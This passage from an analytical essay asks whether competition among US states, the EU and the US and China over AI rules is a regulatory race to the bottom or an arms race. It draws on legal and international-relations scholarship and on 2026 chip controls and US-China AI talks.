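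The law professor William Cary made this view famous in 1974. He feared that competition between states forced them to favour managers over shareholders, and he called for a minimum federal standard (Swire 1996, *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*).

The usual model of a race to the bottom is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government does better by cutting its standards whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In an example with two states and invented numbers, strict rules are worth 3 to a state and lax rules are worth 2. If only one state is lax, businesses worth 2 move there from the other, so the lax state gets 4 and the strict one gets 1.

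| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A is lax** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A and B each do better by being lax, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by both being strict.

Ralph Winter, another law professor, agreed with Cary that competition had loosened company law but thought the result was good for shareholders. A company registered under laws that hurt its investors would find it harder to raise money, and its share price might fall until someone took it over. Swire therefore separates a "race to laxity" from a "race to undesirability". The distinction also applies to AI. Colorado weakened its law, but that alone does not show that the old law was better.

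Even Delaware may be a poor example of competition between states. *Delaware's Competition* (Roe 2003) argues that the state's main competitive pressure comes from the federal government, which can take over an issue when the stakes are high. State AI laws face a similar threat from federal pre-emption.

### Is competition for industry harmful?

Richard Revesz challenged the use of Cary's argument to justify federal environmental standards. Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, sets out his objection in four steps:

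1. States that compete for industry are selling the right to locate there. Competition is good for most markets, so someone has to explain why it would be bad for this one.
2. In a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, competing states choose the best standards for their residents. Each state tightens its rules until a little more environmental quality is worth no more to residents than the wages they would lose.
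3. Under other assumptions, competition can make rules too lax, but it can also make them too strict. A company with market power may extract a lax rule, while a state with market power may impose an excessively strict one.
4. A federal minimum may only move the problem. States that cannot compete on pollution may compete by cutting other protections or public services.

In the invented example, Revesz would question whether strict rules are worth more than lax ones once residents count the wages they give up.

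Swire replied that the model assumes too much. It requires officials to know a rule's costs and benefits, act on their citizens' wishes, and bear all the harm their decisions cause. In practice, pollution crosses borders and companies lobby officials. The assumptions seem at least as unrealistic for AI, because an AI model released in one state can hurt people in every state, and officials know little about the probability of a catastrophe. Revesz accepts that harm across borders can justify federal rules. But such harm would be a reason to regulate AI nationally even if no developer ever moved, so it does not show that states are racing.

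### How trade can raise standards

David Vogel found that trade can also make rules stricter, and called this the California effect. A carmaker that wants to sell in a large market with strict emission rules has to build cleaner cars. Once it has paid for the change, it may want its own government to adopt the same rules. It could then make one version of each car, and its local competitors would have to pay for the change too.

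Vogel and Kagan list four conditions that make this more likely:

- The rule concerns a product rather than the way a company makes it.
- The stricter country has the larger market.
- Compliance is cheap compared with the value of access to that market.
- The exporting country's main customers have much stricter rules than it does.

The evidence for a "California effect" is mixed. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* finds support for it in developing countries' exports of cars and car parts. But *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examines the cost of complying with pollution rules in each US state from 1977 to 1994 and finds that California had at best a minor influence on other states.

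The EU's AI Act meets at least some of the conditions. A developer that wants to sell its most powerful models in Europe has to test them for serious risks, and it may be cheaper to test one version for the whole world. California's frontier law has a similar reach within the United States. But neither law guarantees that other governments will copy the rules. When the EU banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, the United States kept its own rules because complying would have cost too much, and it lost an important export market.

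### Two conditions that governments rarely meet

Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, environmental, corporate and banking rules. They concluded that a race requires companies to move across borders because of differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules to influence those moves. Both conditions rarely held.

More often, politics within each place produced different rules, and people and businesses could choose the place that suited them. When rules became more alike, it was usually because governments had agreed on common standards or copied each other.

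One reason is that regulation plays only a small part in decisions about where to put a factory. In *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, Radaelli lists local opposition, labour costs and access to markets as other influences, and cites research that found environmental rules had no significant effect on the choice of site. He also found that governments seldom kept cutting their rules in response to each other, even inside the EU's single market, where it should have been easiest for businesses to move.

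### Do AI developers move?

Developers have threatened to leave over regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but said within days that it had no plans to leave. In August 2024, OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. State Senator Scott Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based.

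Moving does little to help a company avoid many AI rules, for the reason Wiener gave in his reply. A company that moves its headquarters from San Francisco to Texas still has to follow California's chatbot rules if it serves Californian children. It can avoid those rules only by giving up those customers. Meta did something like this in 2024, when it kept a model that could process images out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation there. That dispute was largely about data protection, and Meta kept its other business in Europe.

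None of these cases involved a frontier developer moving its laboratories because of a safety rule. Threats to move are also poor evidence of what a company would do, since they are easy to make and may be enough to weaken a bill. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its frontier law, which suggests it wasn't looking for a state with looser rules.

Computing work moves more easily. Vogel and Kagan describe an argument by Debora Spar and David Yoffie that races are most likely when products are much the same everywhere, costs or rules differ a lot between countries, and companies can move cheaply without abandoning large investments. Rented computing power fits these conditions well. A developer can train a model in Malaysia instead of China without building anything in either country.

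Chinese developers used foreign data centres when they could not import the best American chips, so there is good evidence of companies moving work to avoid an AI rule. But that rule was a security rule, and the US government responded by extending its controls to the data centres. In a race to the bottom, it would have relaxed the controls to win the business back.

### A rival whose companies would never move

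There is less evidence that governments loosened safety rules to attract developers. Colorado and the EU were concerned about business, which is closer to Cary's argument, but neither gave the loss of developers as its main reason for loosening its rules. British ministers reportedly delayed their frontier AI bill to align with Washington, and a country may do that to please an ally as well as to attract that ally's companies.

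The American argument about China is about strategic competition, in which a government changes its rules to gain power or a technological lead over another state. It doesn't depend on companies relocating, since OpenAI was not going to move to Beijing because the US government wanted to see its safety tests, nor DeepSeek to California when President Trump stopped asking for them. If rivalry influenced the repeal, it was through the hope that American developers would make faster progress at home. The "Regulation Sacrifice" that Abiri criticises is also a form of strategic competition.

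The prisoner's dilemma above depends on businesses moving, so strategic competition requires a separate argument. Suppose A and B are the United States and China, and no developer will move between them. Neither government then gains or loses 2 points from businesses moving. Each gets 3 from strict rules and 2 from lax ones, whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to loosen its rules.

To make cutting worthwhile, its defenders have to show that:

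- the safety rule slows domestic developers enough to affect the country's lead;
- the extra lead is worth more than the lost protection, or more than 1 point in this example;
- the government cannot get the same lead at a lower cost, for example by slowing its rival.

Chip controls are an attempt to hold a rival back. Delaware could compete with New Jersey for company registrations, but it had no comparable way to stop New Jersey from registering companies. Strategic competition can therefore explain why a government tightens security rules while loosening safety rules, though it does not prove that loosening safety rules helps.

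The remedies also differ, because Congress can set a minimum standard for all the states, as Cary wanted it to do for company law, but no authority can do that for the United States and China. The two countries would have to agree on limits and find ways to check that the other was keeping to them.

The United States and China have not simply matched each other's cuts to AI safety rules. China softened its draft chatbot rules in July 2023, and three months later President Biden ordered American developers to report their safety tests. When Trump repealed that requirement in January 2025, China was still reviewing chatbots before their release, so it had not undercut the United States on that point.

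### The kind of rule matters

Competition between jurisdictions can loosen their rules, tighten them or leave them different. *Interjurisdictional Competition and Regulatory Advantage* (Murphy, 2005) offers three related ways to predict which will happen.

Whether rules loosen or tighten depends partly on what they cover. Rules on access to a market tend to become stricter, while rules on production tend to become laxer because they raise a company's costs in one place without affecting what it can sell elsewhere. As the political scientist Fritz Scharpf pointed out, buyers cannot distinguish steel made in a dirty furnace from steel made in a clean one, so a clean producer gets no sales advantage.

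A careless AI laboratory is like a dirty furnace because customers see the finished model, not how well the developer contained its agents during tests. If Murphy's theory is right, rules on internal work should therefore be weaker than rules on public products. China exempts internal use from its chatbot review, and California's frontier law relies on frameworks that developers write themselves. The EU partly avoids the problem by tying production rules to market access, since developers must meet testing and cybersecurity requirements to sell the most powerful models there.

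Murphy's second proposition is that when a few powerful companies dominate a market, they can organise more easily and push for rules that suit them, whether strict or lax. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so their preferences may matter as much as what a rule covers.

The third factor is how easily a company could use its investment elsewhere. When investment can move easily, governments have an incentive to compete by relaxing their rules. Companies tied to operations in several countries may want common rules to reduce their costs, while national differences can last if companies are tied to one country.

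An AI developer can copy model weights to another country in hours, but it cannot move a data centre. Its researchers can move, but less easily than weights. A government may therefore have to worry more about where developers will build their next data centre than about losing existing ones.

*The Structure of Regulatory Competition* (Murphy 2006) extends this approach to cases from offshore finance to infant formula. In the earlier article, Murphy cautions that his propositions cannot fully explain individual cases. They are therefore better for judging which AI rules are vulnerable than for proving why a particular rule changed.

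### Verdict by class

| Class of rule | What changed | Could a company avoid it by moving? | Race to the bottom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and similar duties for high-risk uses | Colorado weakened them; the EU delayed them | Only by giving up local customers | Weak case, based on business costs |
| Disclosure duties | Washington dropped one; three states and the EU added others | Only by giving up those markets | No, mostly copying upwards |
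| Pre-deployment testing | The federal reporting duty ended; a voluntary review for hacking risks followed | Not without leaving the United States | No, though strategic competition may have played a part |
| Chip controls | Scope grew; some sales to China resumed | Yes, by renting abroad, until November 2026 | No, the scope grew in response |
| Weight security | California and the EU added duties; no general federal rule | Only by giving up those markets | No, but fear of falling behind may keep rules weak |

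The rules for high-risk uses come closest to a race to the bottom. The EU and Colorado both planned to impose real duties on companies before they could use AI in hiring or lending, though these were mostly not licences in the strict sense. Both retreated within about two months of each other in 2026, and both were concerned about business. But the complaints in Colorado were local, while the EU was waiting for technical standards. Nothing in their published reasons suggests that one retreat caused the other.

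Disclosure looks more like the pattern in Magnuson (2020). *The Race to the Middle* argues that US states often copy widely used rules instead of competing with each other. Copying lets a state learn from others' experience, gives companies familiar rules that work together across state lines, and reduces the risk of federal intervention. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are very similar, which fits this argument, and the threat of pre-emption gives the states another reason to keep them similar. But three states are far from a majority, and Illinois requires audits that the other two do not.

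Chip controls do face some competitive pressure, because allied suppliers can fill the gap if the United States acts alone. The political scientist Beth Simmons found a similar problem with money laundering. Strict financial centres suffered when other countries stayed lax, and the lax countries had no reason of their own to change, so the strict ones pressed them through international institutions. The United States likewise pressed its allies to adopt chip controls. Since 2025 it has also let China buy better chips, partly on the argument that American companies were losing sales. But it did so as part of a wider bargain with Beijing, not to match looser controls in another supplier country.

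For weight security, the main question is why governments require so little. Competition can keep a standard from rising without lowering it, an effect Vogel and Kagan call "political drag". A government may want a stricter rule but fear that its companies would fall behind, even if the fear is unfounded. Britain's lack of a frontier AI bill may be another example. Drag is hard to prove because nobody can observe the rule a government would have passed without foreign competition. It is the best remaining argument that competition is weakening AI safety, but it can occur without a race to the bottom.

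### Were security rules ever standards?

Someone who believes in a race to the bottom might object that chip controls are irrelevant, because the theory is about standards that protect residents from business, such as limits on pollution. Export controls are tools of foreign policy, so on this view their growth doesn't disprove a race to the bottom.

This objection has some support. Fox points out in *Antitrust and Regulatory Federalism* that the theory of a race to the bottom assumes governments use a law to attract business. Company law fits that assumption, but she found little such competition over antitrust law, where the United States and the EU competed mainly to have other countries copy their models. Some security rules clearly fall outside the theory too. A ban on DeepSeek in the Pentagon places no burden on American developers, and no government would lift it to attract them.

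But according to the theory, governments cut rules because the rules cost businesses money and businesses can go elsewhere, so it should not matter whom a rule protects. The November 2026 chip rule could cost Nvidia tens of billions of dollars in a year, by one bank's estimate, and it affects data centres that could buy other suppliers' chips if good enough ones were available. If fear of losing business drove AI policy in general, Washington should have been reluctant to write this rule. The ban on investing in some Chinese AI companies also keeps American investors out of deals that foreigners can still make.

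Defenders of the race-to-the-bottom explanation can still limit their claim to safety rules, but they then have to explain why California, New York and Illinois tightened theirs. The narrower claim may be true of a few rules, but it cannot explain why security rules tightened while safety rules loosened.

### What would a real race look like?

A real race would leave a recognisable sequence of events:

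1. A developer moves work, or makes a credible plan to move it, because of a particular safety rule.
2. The government weakens that rule, and its records or officials give the possible loss as the reason.
3. Other governments weaken the same kind of rule soon afterwards to keep or win back the business.
4. Developers respond to those cuts, and the governments cut again.

The order of events and the reasons for each cut are better evidence of a race to the bottom than a comparison of the final rules. Governments may end up with similar rules because they copied a law they admire, followed advice from the same experts, signed an agreement, or gave in to foreign pressure. A British decision to follow American policy could have any of these causes. A race could also leave countries with different rules. Vogel and Kagan note that some countries may cut much further than others and some may not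 take part at all.

Illinois's audits will be a good test when they start in 2028. Cary's description would fit if a developer withdrew business from Illinois because of the audits, the legislature repealed them to get it back, and California then dropped its plans for compulsory testing for fear of losing business to Illinois. If Illinois keeps the audits and developers pay for them, it will be another case in which neither of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions held.

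## Is this an arms race?

Rivalry over power explains the growth of American chip controls better than commercial competition does. Politicians often call this rivalry an arms race, but scholars of war use the term more strictly. Their standard examples are the battleships that Britain and Germany built against each other before the First World War and the nuclear missiles of the United States and the Soviet Union.

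### Four conditions

The political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race in *Arms Races: Prerequisites and Results* (1958) as a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fear. He distinguished quantitative races, in which states build more of the weapons they already have, from qualitative races, in which they develop better ones. He thought quantitative races were more likely to end in war, partly because they require increasing sacrifices from the public.

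Colin Gray gave a similar definition in *The Arms Race Phenomenon* (1971). The parties must see each other as adversaries, rapidly increase or improve their arms, and plan their forces with attention to what the other side has done and may do next.

Together the two definitions give four conditions, though only Gray's requires speed:

1. The states see each other as rivals.
2. They compete for military strength.
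3. They build up quickly.
4. Each reacts to the other.

AI competition would be mainly a qualitative race, because a better model usually matters more than another copy of an old one.

### Fear and danger

Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) how states can end up in an arms race that none of them wants. A state that arms only to protect itself may still frighten its neighbours. They arm in response, which may leave everyone less safe. Jervis thought the danger was greatest when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

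AI seems to meet at least the second of Jervis's conditions. Anthropic's Mythos model helped Firefox's developers repair their software, but the same skill could help someone break into it. A rival also cannot tell from the outside whether a data centre is training a hospital assistant or a hacking tool. It is less clear whether AI makes attacking easier than defending, because that depends on how quickly defenders get and use new models.

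In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), Charles Glaser asked instead whether arming is the best response to the danger a state faces. Arming may be the safest choice against a rival determined to expand, even if it provokes a reaction, but restraint or an agreement may work better with a rival that is mostly afraid. A war that follows an arms race therefore doesn't prove that arming was a mistake, because the same danger may have caused both the race and the war.

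American hawks and their critics could both accept Glaser's theory and still disagree about China. Restricting China's access to chips may be worth the hostility it causes if China would use a lead in AI to dominate other countries. But if China is not racing to build superintelligence, American haste may push it to become the competitor that Washington fears.

These theories are about weapons, so applying them to regulation takes some inference. An arms race would give a government reason to guard secrets, keep technology from its rival and remove rules that slow military projects. It would not give a reason to stop testing, since a weapon that fails in battle is of little use. It also would not give a reason to weaken Colorado's rules on software that helps decide who gets a loan.

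### The Cold War embargo

Countries were keeping technology from their rivals long before AI. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. CoCom kept lists of controlled weapons, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses. It was not based on a treaty, and any single member could block an exception. For several years in the 1950s its controls were stricter on China than on the Soviet Union, until Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957.

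CoCom also had trouble with enforcement. In the 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. Today's chip controls, which fit a long tradition of strategic rivalry, have similar problems with smuggling and with allies that want to keep selling.

But denying technology to a rival is different from building up one's own forces. The United States could have ended either its missile buildup or the embargo without ending the other. Huntington and Gray both defined an arms race by what states add to their own forces.

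A simple model by the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson helps to show the difference. Let x and y be the arms of two states:

change in x = ky − ax + g

change in y = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, a and b measure how much cost restrains each state, and g and h measure each state's standing hostility. The numbers below are invented. Both states start with a reaction of 0.5, a cost of 1 and a hostility of 1.

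| Case | First state's arms | Rival's arms |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 2 |
| Denial doubles the rival's cost (b = 2) | 1.43 | 0.86 |
| Denial also triples the rival's hostility (h = 3) | 2 | 2 |

Successful denial reduces both states' arms, because the state that imposes it has less to react to. A build-up would increase them. But if denial makes the rival much more hostile, the benefit disappears.

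Chinese commentators argued in July that more American controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency (Asia Times, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Both could be right, since controls can slow a rival for years and still make it more determined to catch up.

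### How well does AI competition fit?

The United States sees China as a rival. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" on the cover, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) points out. China talks more about cooperation, but it has restricted foreign access to its minerals and technology.

A military purpose is harder to establish. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have orders to adopt AI faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do. But most of the money comes from companies that sell to civilians. Phenomenal World put the 2025 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $320 billion and China's expected AI spending that year at $98 billion.

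China's AI industry also has mostly civilian customers. Its core market has passed 1.2 trillion yuan ($180 billion), and more than 30% of large manufacturers use AI, according to VietnamPlus' *Ngành AI Trung Quốc vượt 180 tỷ USD* (2026). Chinese companies shipped more than 100 million smart devices, including phones and computers with built-in AI, in the first half of 2026.

An army can adapt a commercial model or use the same chips, so civilian spending doesn't rule out military use. The spending is better evidence of companies' motives. Microsoft builds data centres mainly because it expects customers to pay for them, and it would probably keep building them if relations with China improved.

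The build-up is certainly rapid, but it is mostly a build-up of commercial computing power.

The two governments react to each other. China answered American chip controls with mineral controls, and in November 2026 it threatened countermeasures against the new rule on rented computing power. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to expire that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But these are mostly reactions to trade restrictions, whereas in Gray's definition of an arms race, states react to each other's military forces.

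Secrecy around leading models looks more like an arms race, but it may have other explanations. American developers guard their weights, and Anthropic kept Mythos from the public. However, companies also keep secrets from commercial competitors, and Anthropic said it was concerned about hackers in general. Chinese developers often publish their weights, which would be strange in an arms race.

The chip trade is even harder to reconcile with an arms race. Washington has licensed advanced chips for China in return for a share of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", Phenomenal World reports. The licensed chips include the H200, which is neither harmless nor too outdated to matter, and American officials regard computing power as the main limit on Chinese AI.

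### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two countries' cooperation on AI produced little more until May 2026, when President Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that the summit had left strategic competition unchanged.

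The US and China held their first AI dialogue in September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue", according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Beijing said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

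The announcement left out most of what the incident channel would need to work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no starting date and did not define which incidents the two sides would report or what information they would share.

The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. He set out what the governments would have to do first:

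1. Each would require its large AI companies to report serious incidents at home.
2. They would agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other.
3. They would assign technical staff to run the channel.

The first of these steps is a safety rule. The United States has no general federal duty to report incidents, and California's law did not lead to a report after the Hugging Face attack. Without domestic reporting, Washington might learn about an incident from the news at the same time as Beijing, so an effective channel would give both governments a reason to tighten their domestic rules.

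The talks continued in November alongside the dispute over chips. Before leaving for China, Bessent said he wanted the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement.

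It is unclear how much Trump and Xi agreed on. No written statement from the meeting includes the promise to keep humans in charge of military AI, according to VOA. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but gives no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Human involvement might mean that a commander approves each strike, or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

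Trump's position on wider rules was also confusing. He told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. But he also said he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

The governments scheduled the next dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would shift the talks from accident reporting to prevention.

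The Cold War suggests that countries can hold talks like these during an arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreements to limit nuclear arms in 1972, while both continued to improve their missiles. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told a panel that the AI dialogue could help build confidence but that relations might not allow much more. Nothing the two governments have announced limits how many chips they buy or how powerful their models become.

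### Scharre's objection, and a defence of the label

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre rejected the term "arms race" because military spending on AI was too small, at less than 1% of the American defence budget. He also compared AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which countries adopt throughout their economies. The spread of electric motors is not usually called an arms race, even though navies used them.

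Scharre still saw dangers in military competition. Armed forces that fear falling behind may use AI systems before testing them properly. Each side may also hand more decisions to machines to keep up with the other, until battles move too fast for people to control. The promise Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting would address the second danger, if the two governments could agree on what it means.

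Scharre's spending figure is now old. Chatham House (2026) says growing investment in military and dual-use AI is one trend that could change global competition. But civilian investment has also grown enormously, so the military share may still be small.

In *It's Already Too Late to Stop the AI Arms Race* (2016), the historian Edward Geist defended the term "arms race". He pointed out that military funding has supported AI research for much of its history, and that many of AI's dangerous military uses do not involve weapons that choose their own targets. He concluded that governments should manage the race, since it had already begun. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025), an academic forum, argues that there are several overlapping competitions rather than a single AI arms race. In these competitions, AI speeds up existing rivalries, including those over nuclear deterrence, air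 warfare and cyber warfare.

Cyber warfare is the strongest case for calling this an arms race. States know who their rivals are, frontier models have quickly become better at hacking, and intelligence agencies can use them for attacks. The US government's new reviews concentrate on models' hacking ability. But much of the evidence is secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether American and Chinese agencies are reacting to each other's programmes or simply adopting useful tools.

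The term "arms race" therefore fits some military uses of AI but not AI competition as a whole. An arms race in cyber warfare could explain why the National Security Agency tests new models, but not why the Federal Trade Commission cancelled its order against a company whose software wrote fake reviews.

### An innovation race or economic coercion?

*Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (Schmid, Lambach and colleagues, 2025) looks for a middle ground. According to PEASEC, the Darmstadt research group where some of the authors work, governments mix economic and security interests with a desire for status. They see innovation as contributing to national security and rarely take opportunities to cooperate. A German summary, *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025), calls this a "geopolitical innovation race" and argues that the arms-race metaphor distorts how AI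 develops.

An innovation race gives a government reason to remove rules that it thinks hold its companies back. It can also explain chip sales, if the government believes that foreign revenue pays for better chips at home. But it is a weaker explanation for why a government would restrict its own companies' exports.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain such restrictions in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many global networks depend on a few central points. A state can use these points against others if it has legal authority over them and institutions able to use it. It can gather information from their users or cut off its rivals' access. For example, Western governments used the SWIFT banking network to isolate Iranian banks in 2012.

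The chip industry has several such points. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, TSMC makes them and ASML supplies essential machines. The November 2026 rule uses American control over chips in both the ways Farrell and Newman describe, limiting Chinese companies' access to computing power and making data centres find out who owns their customers. China has a similar hold over rare earths.

Control of supply chains also explains why a government might sell to a rival. A customer that depends on American chips has more to lose if Washington later cuts it off. This is roughly what Lutnick meant by addiction. Phenomenal World reports that his remark so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy the H20. A threat to cut off a customer weakens once the customer starts looking for another supplier. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), whose subtitle calls AI competition "the race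 that isn't one", also discusses chips in terms of chokepoints and "managed dependency".

| Description | Tighter chip controls | Licensed sales to China | Looser rules on hiring and lending | Federal hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Expected alongside a build-up | Hard to explain | Not expected | Expected |
| Innovation race | Partly explained | Expected if sales fund research | Expected if the rules slow companies | Partly explained |
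| Economic coercion | Expected | Expected if they create dependence | No prediction | No prediction |

Economic coercion best describes the tightening, because it also explains why governments bargain over their controls. An innovation race best describes the tightening and the loosening together, though it explains chip controls less well. Governments in such a race have reason both to protect valuable technology and to reduce the burden on their own companies. But a race cannot explain why California and New York added safety rules, or why the federal government changed course on the day a new president took office.

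### Does the label change policy?

Bode, Ducci and Lee argue in *Narrating and Practising the US–China “Tech War”* (2025) that the way officials describe competition helps create policy. They studied official American statements on China and technology from January 2009 to March 2024, a period when officials went from describing trade with China as a source of peace to describing it as a threat. They think this change happened gradually and without a master plan, and that it made some policies seem like common sense and took others out of consideration.

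Their account challenges the view that China's rise made confrontation inevitable. But China became more powerful over the same years, so it is hard to separate the effect of the story about its rise from the effect of the rise itself. Their evidence also ends before Trump allowed sales of H20 and H200 chips to China, which reversed part of the policy while he continued to talk about a race.

Supporters and opponents of chip sales now both use the language of an arms race, so that language evidently did not settle whether to sell the chips. Security officials from Trump's first term warned Lutnick that selling the H20 would endanger America's military advantage in AI, while Nvidia argued that selling chips would help America win.

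The idea of an arms race may still influence which arguments people have to make. A company that wants to sell chips to China has to explain why this would not help a rival, and a legislator who wants safety tests has to explain why they would not slow American developers. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) challenges the assumption behind both demands, that one country's gain must be the other's loss. Bessent did not fully share it either. In the interview where he called for American laboratories to keep their lead, he also said that the promise on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".
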